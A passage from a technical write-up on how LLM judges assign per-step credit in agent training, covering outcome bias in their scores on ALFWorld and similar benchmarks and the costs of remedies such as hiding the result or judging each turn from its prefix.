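Fan and colleagues report a more reassuring finding. Their decision model also reads the whole log, whose last line gives the result. Scores based only on that line would be high for the steps of successful episodes and low for those of failed ones. In the first 25 rounds of one ALFWorld training run, the kind of step, such as visiting a new place or picking up an object, explained 39% of the variance in the scores, and the outcome explained 7%. An action that had no effect got the same low score in successful and failed episodes.

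So the scores mostly distinguish between steps, but 7% is not negligible. If half the episodes succeeded, it would mean that scores for steps in successful and failed episodes differed by about half a standard deviation on average. Fan and colleagues also found that a failed episode almost never had a higher average score than the median successful one. Averaging over many steps removes most of the variation within an episode, so even a modest effect of the outcome on each score can separate the averages of successful and failed episodes.

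The effect may also be larger on some steps than the overall figure indicates. In the first round of training, 2,230 of 5,819 steps were invalid or had no effect, and the judge can easily score those near zero whatever the result. The result is more likely to sway the judge on ambiguous steps, such as returning to a room the agent has already searched.

The 7% doesn't directly measure bias either, because agents that succeed probably do take better steps, and an unbiased judge would score those steps higher. The 39% doesn't prove that the judge assigns credit accurately, since a judge could score each kind of step consistently and still misjudge which steps mattered in a particular episode. The figures come from one run on ALFWorld, while the instruction to use the result appears only in the WebShop question.

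A direct test would score the same log twice and change only the last line. Fan and colleagues did not run this test, but their ALFWorld format suits it well because the line about the result replaces the final observation. Any change in the scores would come from the stated result, and the scores for steps that the log describes fully shouldn't change.

### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is to hide the result from the judge, as DRACO and TRIAGE already do. Training loses no information if the trainer adds the outcome separately, as TRIAGE does, and this avoids counting the outcome twice. But the judge loses real evidence, such as whether the product on WebShop was the right one. Removing the official score also hides very little if the rest of the log reveals the result, for example by showing that the tests pass in the last turn.

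**Judging each turn from its prefix** also hides the later turns from the judge. The judge could estimate the chance of success just before and just after each turn, and the difference would be the turn's credit. This credit would be causal in RUDDER's sense, because it would depend only on the past. But the judge would have to forecast how this particular agent will do, which is harder than reading what happened. It may also miss a mistake that only becomes visible when a test fails 30 turns later.

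The computation required is another obstacle. In the SWE-bench set-up with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode, reading every prefix from the beginning would take about 4.3 million tokens, or 32 times as many as reading the episode once. Storing the model's computation on the text that the prefixes share would reduce this. He and colleagues didn't fully test hiding later steps from the judge. Their partial log always ended at 60%, so when the judge considered an early step, it could still see many of the steps that followed.

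**Showing both possible results** means asking for two ratings of each turn, one with the log ending in success and one with it ending in failure. The trainer can average them, weighted by the chance of each result. In the example with two equally likely edits, a judge that follows Bayes' rule would give 0.75 and 0.375, and the average is

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.6,

which is the rating before the result was known. If the judge overreacted by 0.1 in each direction, the average would be 0.62, so most of the bias would cancel. However, this also cancels the real evidence in the result, at twice the cost of hiding it. The method is more useful for choosing a judge, because the gap between the two ratings shows how strongly the judge reacts to the result. It works only when both endings are believable. A log in which the agent never finds the object it needs can't plausibly end in success.

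A local window focuses the judge on the turn and its immediate effects. TRIAGE's window includes up to five turns after the one being judged, so a repair two turns later can still make a bad edit look harmless. Leaving out those later turns would prevent this, but the judge would then see only the edit and the environment's reply. Both versions miss effects that appear outside the window.

Besides restricting what the judge sees, having it reason before answering may improve it. TRIAGE's smallest judge improved greatly when it reasoned first with the same window, so at least some of its errors came from answering without reasoning.
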